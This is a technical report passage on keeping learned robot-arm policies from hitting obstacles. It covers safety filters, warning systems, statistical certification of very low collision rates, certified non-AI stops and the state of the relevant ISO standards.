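A computer applies the limit in steps, which must also be short enough that the arm can't reach the post in one step. AEGIS runs 20 times a second, so the arm holds each speed for 50 milliseconds and covers half the remaining distance per step. At 5 steps a second, it would cover twice the remaining distance in one step and hit the post. Delayed measurements can also cause a collision. If each measurement is 50 milliseconds old when the arm acts on it, the arm in the example runs about 2 mm into the post.

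### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't touch the obstacle if three assumptions hold, each of which can fail at the post. The filter must have identified the right obstacle, both ellipsoids must fully enclose the real objects, and the arm must move as commanded.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The sensed shapes enclose the real ones | Glare removes the edge of the post from the depth image |
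| The shapes cover every part that could hit something | The filter protects the gripper, but the elbow or the carried part hits the post |
| The arm moves as commanded, without delay | A joint lags behind in a fast turn |
| The arm starts in a safe state, and a safe command exists at every step | Two constraints conflict, or the arm can't brake hard enough |

Filters differ in what they do when no command satisfies all the constraints. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) executes the policy's original command and records the event, so it gives no protection when the constraints are hardest to meet. Agarwal therefore presents the fall in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

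The filter needs a margin to allow for sensing errors. If the policy keeps pushing toward the post, the filter holds the arm at a distance m from the sensed surface, and the arm touches the post if the sensing error exceeds m. For a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the probability of contact is Φ(−m/σ), the same formula as for clearance. With σ = 4 mm, limiting this probability to 1 in 10,000 requires a margin of 15 mm. If the policy pushes toward the post in only 1 of 100 episodes, 9.3 mm is enough. A margin does not help if the post is missing from the map.

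### Steering the draw instead of correcting the command

A filter that checks one command at a time may act too late for the arm to detour smoothly. The arm brakes in front of the obstacle while the policy keeps commanding it forward, and it may get stuck there. Guided sampling is meant to prevent this by influencing the action chunk while the policy is still generating it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) does this for π0.5. At each of the ten sampling steps, a program predicts where the unfinished chunk would take the gripper. If any predicted position violates a CBF condition, the program makes the smallest correction to the chunk that satisfies the condition at every position. The network then refines the corrected chunk in the next step, so a detour can begin well before the obstacle.

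On SafeLIBERO, 82.8% of their episodes were free of collisions and 81.6% succeeded. They compare this with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS when the policy controls the gripper's position but not its rotation. However, their program took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras, so part of the difference may come from better information.

Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026), in *BayesFP*, treat guidance as a change of probabilities. A cost J(x) measures how badly a motion x violates the constraints, and the sampler aims for

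p(x) ∝ p_policy(x) exp(βJ(x))

where β is negative and sets the strength of the guidance. The program generates many candidate motions in parallel, weights them by how well they fit this distribution, and picks one according to the weights.

The exponential is never zero, so a path through the post becomes less likely but not impossible. Suppose βJ is −5 for any path through the post and 0 for any other. If the policy draws a path through the post once in 5,000 times, guidance lowers this to about once in 740,000. But if someone puts an obstacle on the usual route and 99% of draws lead through it, about 40% still do after guidance. Sirigiri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the chosen motion nearly satisfies the constraints. The bound contains constants that depend on the problem, so an operator can't get a collision rate directly from it.

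The corrections in English and colleagues are constraints rather than preferences, but they apply to the gripper's predicted positions. The arm can still hit the post if the part slips halfway through the chunk or the arm strays from the predicted path. Guided sampling and filtering work well together because guidance reduces how often the policy sends the arm toward the post, and a filter can still correct the command just before the arm executes it.

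### Results for AEGIS and VLPSA

In the full action space, where the policy controls the gripper's position and rotation, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes on SafeLIBERO from 17.1% to 68.9% and the success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. Hu and colleagues explain that the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then blocked its view of the target.

AEGIS protects only the gripper, while VLPSA, from Wilkinson and colleagues, protects the whole arm and whatever it holds. VLPSA divides the workspace into cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in free space. The filter uses this function as h and enforces the CBF condition at several hundred points spread over the arm and the held object. When the gripper closes on an object, VLPSA adds points for it.

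Computing time limits how small such a filter's grid cells can be. With 1 cm cells throughout a cube 2.4 m wide, one update took 262 milliseconds. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells around the task, which cuts the update time to 8.5 milliseconds. On their real arm, the filter ran 150 times a second while the policy produced 10 chunks a second, so the filter could react to obstacles between inferences.

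Over 1,600 simulated episodes, VLPSA raised the collision-free share from 23.1% to 91.2%. It would be wrong to conclude that it beats AEGIS by 91.2% to 68.9%, because Wilkinson and colleagues changed the test in four ways:

- They counted collisions by the visible surfaces of objects.
- They adjusted the criteria for success.
- They gave AEGIS the correct obstacle instead of asking a vision-language model.
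- They ran every controller 100 times a second instead of 20.

The table shows how much such choices matter. All three studies used SafeLIBERO and a π0.5 model trained on LIBERO.

| Study | No filter | AEGIS | The study's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 17.1% | 68.9% | – |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% (VLPSA) |
| Agarwal, obstacles at rest | 16.6% | 69.3% | 73.0% (gripper, wrist and forearm) |

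Only figures in the same row are comparable. In the second row, VLPSA collided in 8.8% of episodes and AEGIS in 27.0%, about three times as many. But AEGIS completed more tasks, and the two had similar shares of episodes that were both successful and collision-free, at 52.1% for VLPSA and 54.4% for AEGIS.

### Where the remaining collisions come from

Hu and colleagues attribute most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to perception. Sometimes the program picked the wrong obstacle, got an obstacle's position wrong, or discarded so many points that the ellipsoid was too small. They add that unprotected parts of the arm occasionally hit something.

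Other tests suggest that better perception alone would not prevent every collision. Agarwal gave a filter the exact shape and position of the obstacle. Collisions still occurred in 21.9% of episodes when the filter protected only the gripper, and in 14.4% when it also protected the wrist and forearm but not the elbow or upper arm. Agarwal counted a collision whenever the obstacle moved more than 1 mm, so the arm may not have touched the obstacle in some of these episodes.

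Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a filter covering the whole robot and the whole scene should have no real collisions, and give three reasons why VLPSA had some:

- The cameras never saw some obstacles.
- Some held objects slipped a long way in the gripper after the grasp.
- The simulator's invisible contact margins, described earlier, pushed the arm off its path.

The last is a fault of the simulator, but the other two can happen on any real arm.

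Outdated information also causes collisions. Park and colleagues tested a filter that recorded the obstacle's position at the start of each episode and never updated it. With moving obstacles, the robot collided in 71% of episodes on average, compared with 76% without a filter and 27% with a filter that updated the positions at every step. Naming errors are rarer but harder to notice. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model in Agarwal's system gave a plausible but wrong description, and the filter protected the wrong object.

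The arm at the post avoids several of these problems. The post doesn't move, so the operator can measure its position once and enter it by hand, which is much more accurate than fitting a shape to camera data. In Agarwal's static tests, the median error in the obstacle's centre was 20.8 mm, about as large as the clearance at the post.

The carried part is harder to account for because it can shift in the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues enlarge its outline by the greatest distance it might shift. If a part can slip by 20 mm, the enlarged outline fills a 20 mm clearance, and the filter will interfere with ordinary passes. The operator then needs a wider route or a better grip.

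A filter also helps least when it depends on the same sensors as the policy. If glare hides the post in 1% of episodes and the policy hits it in 5% of those, there will be about 5 collisions in 10,000 episodes. A filter that uses the same camera may prevent none of them, even if it prevents every collision in good light. The reduction measured on SafeLIBERO, where most collisions involve an obstacle in plain view, is therefore not a sound estimate for a policy that collides once in a thousand episodes.

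### Tests on physical arms

Hardware tests of these layers are still small. In *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer is itself a learned policy. A small network takes the VLA's action chunk as a reference path, along with the joint positions and the position and size of nearby obstacles, and outputs the action the arm executes. It was trained with reinforcement learning in simulation to follow the path, complete the task and avoid contact. Training penalized collisions, but no constraint rules them out.

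Zou and colleagues then ran the network on a real UR7e arm without further training. Markers on the obstacles gave their positions, which made perception easier than in most workplaces. The arm did two tasks, each with still and with moving obstacles, and ran 15 trials in each of the four settings. Collision rates fell from 73–100% to 20–40%. Agarwal tested a CBF filter on a small SO-101 arm while a person carried the obstacle across its path. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for both experiments.

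| Test | Trials with a collision | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Stem, setting with the fewest collisions | 3 of 15 | 4% to 48% |
| VLA-Stem, setting with the most collisions | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |
| Agarwal, with filter | 3 of 16 | 4% to 46% |
| Agarwal, without filter | 11 of 16 | 41% to 89% |

The filter's benefit in Agarwal's test is unlikely to be chance, since a difference this large would appear in only about 1% of such experiments if the filter had no effect. But even the lowest figure in the last column is 400 times the operator's limit. The tests used obstacles placed where the policy was likely to hit them, so their results are a poor guide to the collision rate in ordinary production. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a real arm, including a session in which a person repeatedly got in its way, but they did only a few runs and did not measure a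 collision rate.

### Stalls, failed tasks and misleading collision rates

A filter moves the arm to positions that are rare in the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the gripper higher than in almost any demonstration, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to the task. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the policy repeatedly reach for an object that the filter kept it from touching. In one group of SafeLIBERO tasks, VLPSA lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. In Agarwal's static tests, the arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter, and in 21.9% with a filter that protected the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper.

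Zou and colleagues examined episodes in which a robot arm using a CBF filter based on AEGIS avoided collisions but failed the task. Near an object, the filter's small corrections often spoiled the grasp. When a large obstacle blocked the way, the detour took the arm so far from its usual path that the policy couldn't recover. With moving obstacles, the arm often failed the grasp early and never reached the part of the task where it would have met the obstacle, which accounts for some of the low collision rate.

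In an extreme case from the ablation tests, a safety network trained without the VLA's path collided in only 1.6% of episodes with moving obstacles but never completed the task. With the path, it collided in 31% and succeeded in 42%.

The operator can guard against this by counting collisions per pass of the post as well as per episode. Suppose an unfiltered arm passes the post once per episode and hits it in 4 of 10,000 episodes. If a filter makes half the episodes fail before the arm reaches the post but makes the remaining passes no safer, the rate per episode falls to 2 in 10,000, while the rate per pass stays at 4 in 10,000.

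Stalls also carry some risk. An arm that stops 2 mm from the post is safe only if the sensors stay accurate to 2 mm for as long as it is there, and someone may have to reach into the cell to free it. The policy and filter also need to be tested together. The filter changes the policy's later inputs, so multiplying the unfiltered policy's collision rate by the share of collisions the filter misses doesn't give the residual risk.

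### Warnings with a calibrated threshold

A warning system computes a score during each episode and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold with few assumptions:

1. Run M successful episodes and record the highest score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, δ.
3. Sort the M scores from low to high, and use the one in position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

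A new successful episode from the same distribution then raises a false alarm with probability at most δ. With 99 episodes and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. At 60 episodes an hour, a 5% false alarm rate could produce three an hour. To limit false alarms to an average of one a day, the operator needs δ = 1/1,440 and at least 1,439 successful episodes, or about a day of running.

STAC, a method Agia describes, uses this kind of calibration for policies that generate chunks of actions from noise. It draws many chunks at each inference. Successive chunks overlap in time, so STAC compares the actions drawn for the shared time steps with those drawn at the previous inference. It sums the differences over the episode, and a large total means the policy's planned actions keep changing.

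STAC's guarantee covers false alarms but not missed collisions. Its calibration uses only successful episodes, which don't show how a collision would score. A policy that wavers between passing the post on the left and on the right would probably trigger an alarm. A policy that always turns too tightly around the post is consistent, so it may hit the post without triggering an alarm.

To limit missed collisions, the operator has to calibrate the warning system on recorded collisions. If the threshold is just below the lowest of nine recorded collision scores, the system misses at most 10% of new collisions on average. But that average is over all the sets of nine collisions the operator might have recorded, and there is up to a 39% chance of recording a set that leads the system to miss more than 10%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid,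 Snyder and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about conformal methods, with a simple example in which the method met a target on average but many of the individual predictors did not.

### Predictors that learn from failures

Farid and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds with high probability for the predictor actually in use. They train a neural network to predict from camera images whether the policy is about to fail, and bound its error with PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned predictor can do on new cases than on its training cases:

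error in new scenes ≤ error in training scenes + √((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

N is the number of training scenes, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and K measures how far training moved the network from its starting point. The error includes both false alarms and missed failures, and a second version of the bound limits each separately.

In one of their tests, a robot arm had to pick up a mug. An attempt failed if the arm didn't lift the mug or pressed on it with more than 20 newtons before grasping it. For a policy that failed in about 12% of simulated scenes, the bound on wrong predictions was 8.7% and the measured rate was 5.8%. For a policy that failed in about 22%, the bound was 13.0% and the measured rate was 10.1%. In 60 trials of these two policies on a real arm, the predictor gave five false alarms and missed one of eleven failures. With so few failures, the true share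 it misses could be as high as 36% at 95% confidence.

Farid and colleagues warn that their approach may not give meaningful guarantees for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time, because so few training scenes would contain a failure. The arm at the post has a stricter limit, at which 10,000 training scenes would contain about one collision. A predictor that never raises an alarm would be wrong in only about 1 of 10,000 episodes, so a low overall error rate would not show that a predictor can detect collisions.

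With 5,000 training scenes and 95% confidence, the square root in the formula is at least 2.8 percentage points, even if K is zero. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 700 million scenes. The theory also assumes a deterministic policy, so with a stochastic policy each training scene would have to include a fresh draw of the policy's noise.

### Measuring distance instead of the policy's confidence

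*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, October 2026) tested whether a policy's own outputs show when a collision is near. It used six published policies that follow written instructions to steer a simulated robot through buildings. At each decision, the study recorded whether a collision followed within the next three movements, and it compared several possible warning signals.

Each signal was measured by its AUROC, the probability that a moment before a collision scores higher than a moment without one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the main set of routes, the policies' own outputs, such as how evenly they spread their scores over the options, had values between 0.30 and 0.67. The distance to obstacles, computed from depth images, reached 0.76 to 0.83. A record of places where the robot had already got stuck reached 0.86 to 0.98, but it can't warn of the first contact at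 a new place.

Even 0.83 is modest for a safety warning. If the scores before collisions and at other times were Gaussian with equal spread, an alarm that caught 90% of the dangerous moments would also go off at nearly half of the harmless ones.

Pham and colleagues also built a guard that blocks risky forward steps and turns the robot toward free space. In simulations where obstacles stop the robot, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the steps that ended in a collision, depending on the policy. About half of the remaining collision steps happened during the guard's own escape moves. An arm that backs away from the post can also hit something behind it, so both the alarm and the response to it need testing.

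This result comes from simulated navigation, not from a robot arm. The policies' internal layers may also contain information about collisions that is missing from their final scores. Still, the result favours measuring the distance to the post directly. A flow-matching policy doesn't output such scores, although the spread of repeated draws could serve as a score.

### A late warning is a miss

An alarm is useful only if the arm can still stop. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the arm needs

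stopping distance = v t + v²/(2a)

The reaction time includes taking the image, computing the score and sending the stop signal. The table is based on assumed values of t = 0.1 seconds and a = 5 m/s².

| Speed | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 10 mm | 1 mm | 11 mm |
| 0.25 m/s | 25 mm | 6 mm | 31 mm |
| 0.5 m/s | 50 mm | 25 mm | 75 mm |
| 1.0 m/s | 100 mm | 100 mm | 200 mm |

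If the arm is moving toward the post at 0.5 m/s, an alarm raised 50 mm away comes too late. If the score updates only when the policy produces a new chunk every half second, the arm can travel another 250 mm before the alarm. To stop within 20 mm, the arm would have to approach at no more than 0.17 m/s. Slowing down near the post may therefore help more than a better predictor. Whether the stop itself works every time depends on the robot's safety-rated parts.

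Farid and colleagues accounted for stopping time when they tested their predictor on a small drone. The drone needed about half a second to stop, so the predictor had to recognise a crash ten images ahead. In 30 flights among obstacles, the predictor missed none of the 11 crashes. For the mug task, however, they counted any alarm before the failure as correct. In one trial the alarm came at the last step, just before a finger hit the rim of the mug.

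The operator can use the soft dummy post to measure how many collisions the alarm catches in time. The arm keeps moving after each alarm, and a computer records when the alarm and any contact occur. A collision counts as caught only if the alarm came early enough for the arm to have stopped before contact.

Suppose the policy alone collides in 2% of episodes and the system catches 90% of these collisions in time. The remaining rate is 2% × 10% = 0.2%, still 20 times the limit. The system must catch 29 out of 29 collisions to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, because a system that catches exactly 90% would catch all 29 only 4.7% of the time. At a collision rate of 2%, collecting 29 collisions takes about 1,450 episodes, or one day.

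To reduce the collision rate from 2% to the limit of 1 in 10,000, the warning system would have to catch 99.5% of collisions. Showing that it does takes 598 catches in 598 collisions, or about 29,900 episodes at the 2% rate. The ordinary test, in which the arm stops at every alarm and the operator counts the contacts that still happen, takes about as many: 29,956 episodes without a collision. Testing the warning system separately saves time only if the operator can produce collisions faster than they occur in production, for example by using more badly placed parts, and if the system catches those collisions as often as those in normal use.

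## Certifying a very low collision rate

Three weeks of collision-free trials can support a limit of one collision per 10,000 episodes, which may be enough if touching the post only spoils a part. If a collision could injure someone, buyers and inspectors expect a far lower rate. They often take their figure from machinery standards, but the figures in those standards are not collision rates.

### What a performance level measures

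ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, assigns a performance level (PL) to each safety function, such as a stop that trips when someone opens the door of the robot cell. Each level corresponds to a range of PFHd, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from acting when needed, so a fault that stops the arm unnecessarily doesn't count.

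| Performance level | PFHd | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in 1 million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Checking a PL d stop by observation would take 114 years, so an engineer calculates its PFHd from the known failure rates of the sensor, the logic and the brakes, whether there is a second channel, and the share of faults that self-tests detect.

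PFHd is not a collision rate, because a broken stop does no harm until the arm heads for the post, and an arm with a working stop can still hit the post if nobody set the stop up to protect it. There is also no equivalent calculation for a policy, because its errors are design faults, while relays and brakes wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure on thousands of copies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that reliability figures for hardware have traditionally covered only physical failures, not design faults.

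Suppose the operator wanted the policy itself to collide no more than once per million hours, the upper end of PL d. At 60 episodes an hour, that is about 1.7 collisions per 100 million episodes. By the formula for a clean test, showing with 95% confidence that the policy meets this limit would take about 3 million hours without a collision, or about 340 years on one robot. The operator's actual limit is 0.006 collisions an hour, 6,000 times higher.

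### The case against testing alone

The best-known version of this argument comes from aviation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

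Butler and Finelli also considered whether a record of repairs could replace part of the testing. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended that trend and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the aviation target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of waiting, because the bugs that survive longest appear most rarely. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failure, its estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

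Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that needs only one input a day and that a computer can test in a tenth of a second per input. Such a system could reach the aviation target in 1.3 years of testing. An arm that runs one episode a minute is closer to this case than a flight computer is. Running 180 million episodes, or 3 million hours of operation, at the speed of Kim's simulator would take more than nine years on one graphics card or a few days on a thousand, and it would measure only the simulated arm's collision rate.

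*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes this calculation for cars. The death rate on American roads is 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would require 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. At the post, the same precision requires the roughly one million episodes mentioned earlier, or almost two years on one robot.

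More common events take less testing. A few million miles of driving can show that the injury rate is acceptable, because injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths. Similarly, a few weeks of trials can show whether the arm meets the operator's limit, but not whether it meets a limit thousands of times lower.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a perfect record allows us to predict. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of m further clean episodes after n clean ones is

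P(next m clean) = n / (n + m)

After 29,956 clean episodes, the chance that the next 10,000 are also clean is 75%, and the chance that the next 29,956 are all clean is 50%. By the same rule, an observer must see a million clean hours to have even odds that the next million will be clean.

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

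### Fleets

A thousand arms collect 3 million hours in 125 days. Large numbers of copies in service have proved that some products are very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Hours from different arms can be pooled only if every arm runs the same version of the policy and does a similar job. Even then, the result is an average over the fleet. If one arm in a thousand collided every 1,000 hours because of a crooked camera and the other 999 never did, the average would still be one collision per million hours. The evidence is also available only after the fleet has been deployed. That is acceptable when a collision would only scratch a part, but it can't justify the first decision to let people stand next to the arm.

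### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may know more than the trials show, for example how earlier versions behaved. Bayesian statistics can include this as a prior, a probability distribution for the collision rate before the test. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ clean hours, the chance of another t clean hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

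With a = 1, the prior has the same effect as b hours of collision-free testing. If an assessor tests for 1,000 hours without a collision and wants even odds that the next million hours will also be collision-free, b has to be 999,000, so the conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior.

An assessor can rarely defend a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The method considers every distribution that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most g, and let L be the limit, which is higher than g. The worst case puts probability c exactly at g and the rest just above L, where a bad arm is hardest to detect. After n clean episodes, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is therefore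 at least

c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − L)ⁿ]

The table shows how many clean episodes the operator needs for 95% confidence in the limit of 1 in 10,000, if g is 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence c before the test | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the assessor is 50% confident before testing that the collision rate is ten times lower than the limit, that saves nothing compared with the ordinary test of 29,956 collision-free episodes. Prior confidence of 90% shortens the test by almost three quarters, and 95% leaves nothing to test because the assessor has already assumed the result. For a limit of one collision per million hours, 90% prior confidence still leaves about 830,000 hours of testing, or 95 years on one robot.

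The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for a development method that has succeeded all n times it was used. An observer with no earlier opinion of the method should expect the next success with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes give 90%. But a success here means a policy with a collision rate of at most 1 in 100,000, and showing that for a single policy takes about 300,000 episodes without a collision. Showing it for eight policies would take 2.4 million episodes, while the hardware studies described so far ran a few hundred at most for any one policy.

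### Evidence after retraining

All this evidence applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it may be than the old one. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A programmer can sometimes show that a repair affects only one function, but retraining can change a policy's behaviour everywhere. New demonstrations that improve the grip on rotated parts, for example, may also shift the arm's route past the post.

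The conservative formula can estimate how much the old version's record reduces the testing needed for the new one. Suppose 100,000 clean episodes have made the operator 95% sure that the old version's collision rate is below 3 in 100,000, and the operator thinks it 80% likely that the new version is no worse. If the two judgements are independent, the operator can be 76% confident that the new version's rate is also below 3 in 100,000. The operator then needs about 25,600 clean episodes with the new version to be 95% confident that it meets the limit, only 15% fewer than with no history.

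An operator who retrains every month would therefore spend more than half of each month requalifying the arm. To catch a bad version early with a quicker test, the operator can repeat the earlier check on recorded images with both versions and reject the new one if its planned paths come closer to the post. Passing this check isn't enough to certify the new version. In their account of robot learning, Gao and colleagues validate new weights before releasing them, and activate them on a robot as a separate step after release. Keeping these steps separate lets the old version work while the new one is being tested.

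### Arguments from structure

A crane that holds twice its rated load will almost certainly hold the rated load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning usually fails for software because it requires a stress that engineers can identify and a system that responds smoothly to it. For an arm near an obstacle, small clearance is such a stress. If the arm never touches the dummy post at 10 mm, there is good reason to trust that ordinary scatter won't cause a collision at 30 mm, but the argument does not cover the rare cases where the arm takes a wrong route.

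Redundancy can also support a structural argument. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 episodes and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs gained much less than this in experiments, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the other. Suppose two policies each fail in 10% of the hardest 1% of scenes, independently within those scenes, and never elsewhere. Each fails once in 1,000 episodes, but they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent across all scenes.

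A mathematical proof does not require counting failures, but it applies to a model of the arm rather than the arm itself. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods of checking robot policies, found that formal methods can give strong guarantees if the criteria, estimated positions and assumed dynamics accurately represent the real task. For a camera-based policy beside a post, the estimated positions and assumed dynamics are only approximate.

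Johnson and Butler conclude in *Design for Validation* that the reliability of an aircraft computer system should not depend on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. A policy's collision rate of around one in 100 million is such a quantity. The best remedy at the post is to make the rate irrelevant, for example with a mechanical end stop that keeps the arm from reaching the post.

### Certifying the stop and leaving the policy uncertified

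When the arm has to work within reach of the obstacle, engineers usually assume that the policy may do anything, so they put a separate, simpler function around it and certify that instead. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), lists this arrangement as the use of non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

Three such functions are common on robot arms:

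- A keep-out zone. The safety controller calculates the arm's position from the joint sensors and stops the arm if it enters a fixed region around the post.
- A speed limit. It doesn't prevent contact, but it shortens the stopping distance and makes any impact milder.
- A force limit. It stops the arm once the contact force passes a threshold.

None of them depends on the cameras or on the policy's random numbers. They also remain valid after retraining to a greater extent than a trial record does, because a new policy doesn't change the stop's wiring or logic. But a new policy can change the situations the stop has to handle. If it approaches the post faster than the old one, stopping tests at the old speed no longer apply. A certified speed limit solves this problem, provided that the tests included the highest speed it allows.

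When the clearance is small, a keep-out zone forces the arm to slow down or stop often. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, an arm at 0.25 m/s needs 31 mm to stop, so the zone must extend at least 31 mm from the post. An arm that normally passes at 20 mm would trip it every time. At 0.1 m/s the arm needs 11 mm, which leaves 9 mm for variation between passes. If the smallest clearance has σ = 5 mm, about 3.6% of passes would still trip the stop, or two an hour. The operator may find it cheaper to move the post than to accept the slower speed and remaining stops.

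### Multiplying the two probabilities

Call an episode a demand if the arm would touch the post unless something stopped it. Then

P(collision) = P(demand) × P(stop fails | demand)

If each factor is at most 1%, the collision rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The operator can test them separately:

1. Switch the stop off, put the soft dummy in place of the post, and run 368 production episodes. If none ends in contact, the chance of a demand is below 1% with 97.5% confidence.
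2. Switch the stop on and stage 368 demands, in which the arm heads for the dummy. If the stop prevents contact every time, its chance of failing is below 1% with 97.5% confidence.

Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so their product holds with at least 95% confidence. The two tests together take 736 trials, compared with 29,956 for the direct test.

The policy may not be good enough for the first test. Suppose 20 of 1,000 episodes are demands. The 97.5% upper bound on the demand rate is then 3.1%, so the stop must fail in no more than 0.33% of demands. Showing this takes about 1,130 staged demands without a failure, which is still a small effort.

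As with warning systems, the saving comes entirely from staging the demands, so the staged demands have to resemble real ones. Suppose they resemble nine out of ten real demands, and the stop fails in 1% of those. In the other tenth, the part has slipped so far that it sticks out of the outline the safety controller assumes, and the stop always comes too late. The stop then fails in 10.9% of real demands. If demands occur in 1% of episodes, the collision rate is 10.9 in 10,000 episodes, about eleven times the limit, although both tests may have been clean.

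Staged demands should therefore vary everything that could affect the stop: speed, direction, the part of the arm that leads, the weight and position of the carried part, and brake temperature. Recordings of real near misses and contacts with the dummy are a good source of these demands. The operator can replay the recorded joint motions with the stop switched on, and add harder versions.

With demands in 1% of episodes, the arm needs its stop about once every 100 minutes, so a stop that breaks unnoticed soon leads to a collision. PFHd therefore approximates the rate of collisions caused by hardware faults in the stop, which for a PL d stop is at most about one per million hours. The operator's limit allows 6,000 collisions in that time. Almost all of the remaining risk must come from demands that an intact stop can't handle, and the performance level doesn't measure those.

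Littlewood and Strigini mention a cautious limit that is useful for stops that rely on complex software. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, still in draft when they wrote, safety-critical software could not be assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developers claimed. Even at that limit, a stop needed in 1% of episodes would give a collision rate of one in a million episodes.

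### Where a certified stop gives no cover

The usual safety functions protect people from injury but can fail to prevent other kinds of damage. A force limit, for example, acts only after contact. If it trips at 50 newtons and a glass breaks at 20, the glass breaks first. A force limit doesn't protect the parts in the running example either, because the lightest graze spoils their finish.

A keep-out zone covers only the obstacles that somebody entered in advance. If a technician leaves a tray beside the post, the policy may be the only layer that could avoid the tray. CBF filters that build a map from camera images cover more obstacles, but they bring back the perception errors that a fixed zone avoids, and certifying the perception is as hard as certifying the policy.

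Tasks that require contact are the hardest case. To press a part into its seat with 60 newtons, the arm needs permission to touch the seat and a force limit above 60 newtons. With those settings, the stop can't distinguish a correct insertion from a part jammed at an angle. The operator can restrict the exception to a small region and a low speed, but within those limits the collision rate again depends on the policy alone.

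### The rules at the end of 2026

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial arms, and its current edition dates from 2025. According to BSI, the British standards body, one part covers the robots, the other covers their integration, and neither covers the risks of mobile robots. The new edition includes the contact limits for people working beside robots, which ISO had published separately in TS 15066. It sets requirements for safety functions but does not specify a permitted collision rate for the program that moves the arm.

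Two newer documents often come up in discussions of learned robots. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover functional safety with AI. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, it will contain requirements both for AI inside a safety function and for non-AI functions that guard an AI system. It was still in draft on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, the examples. ISO 25785-1 is also a committee draft, and ISO limits it to mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, such as humanoids, so it won't apply to an arm bolted to the floor.

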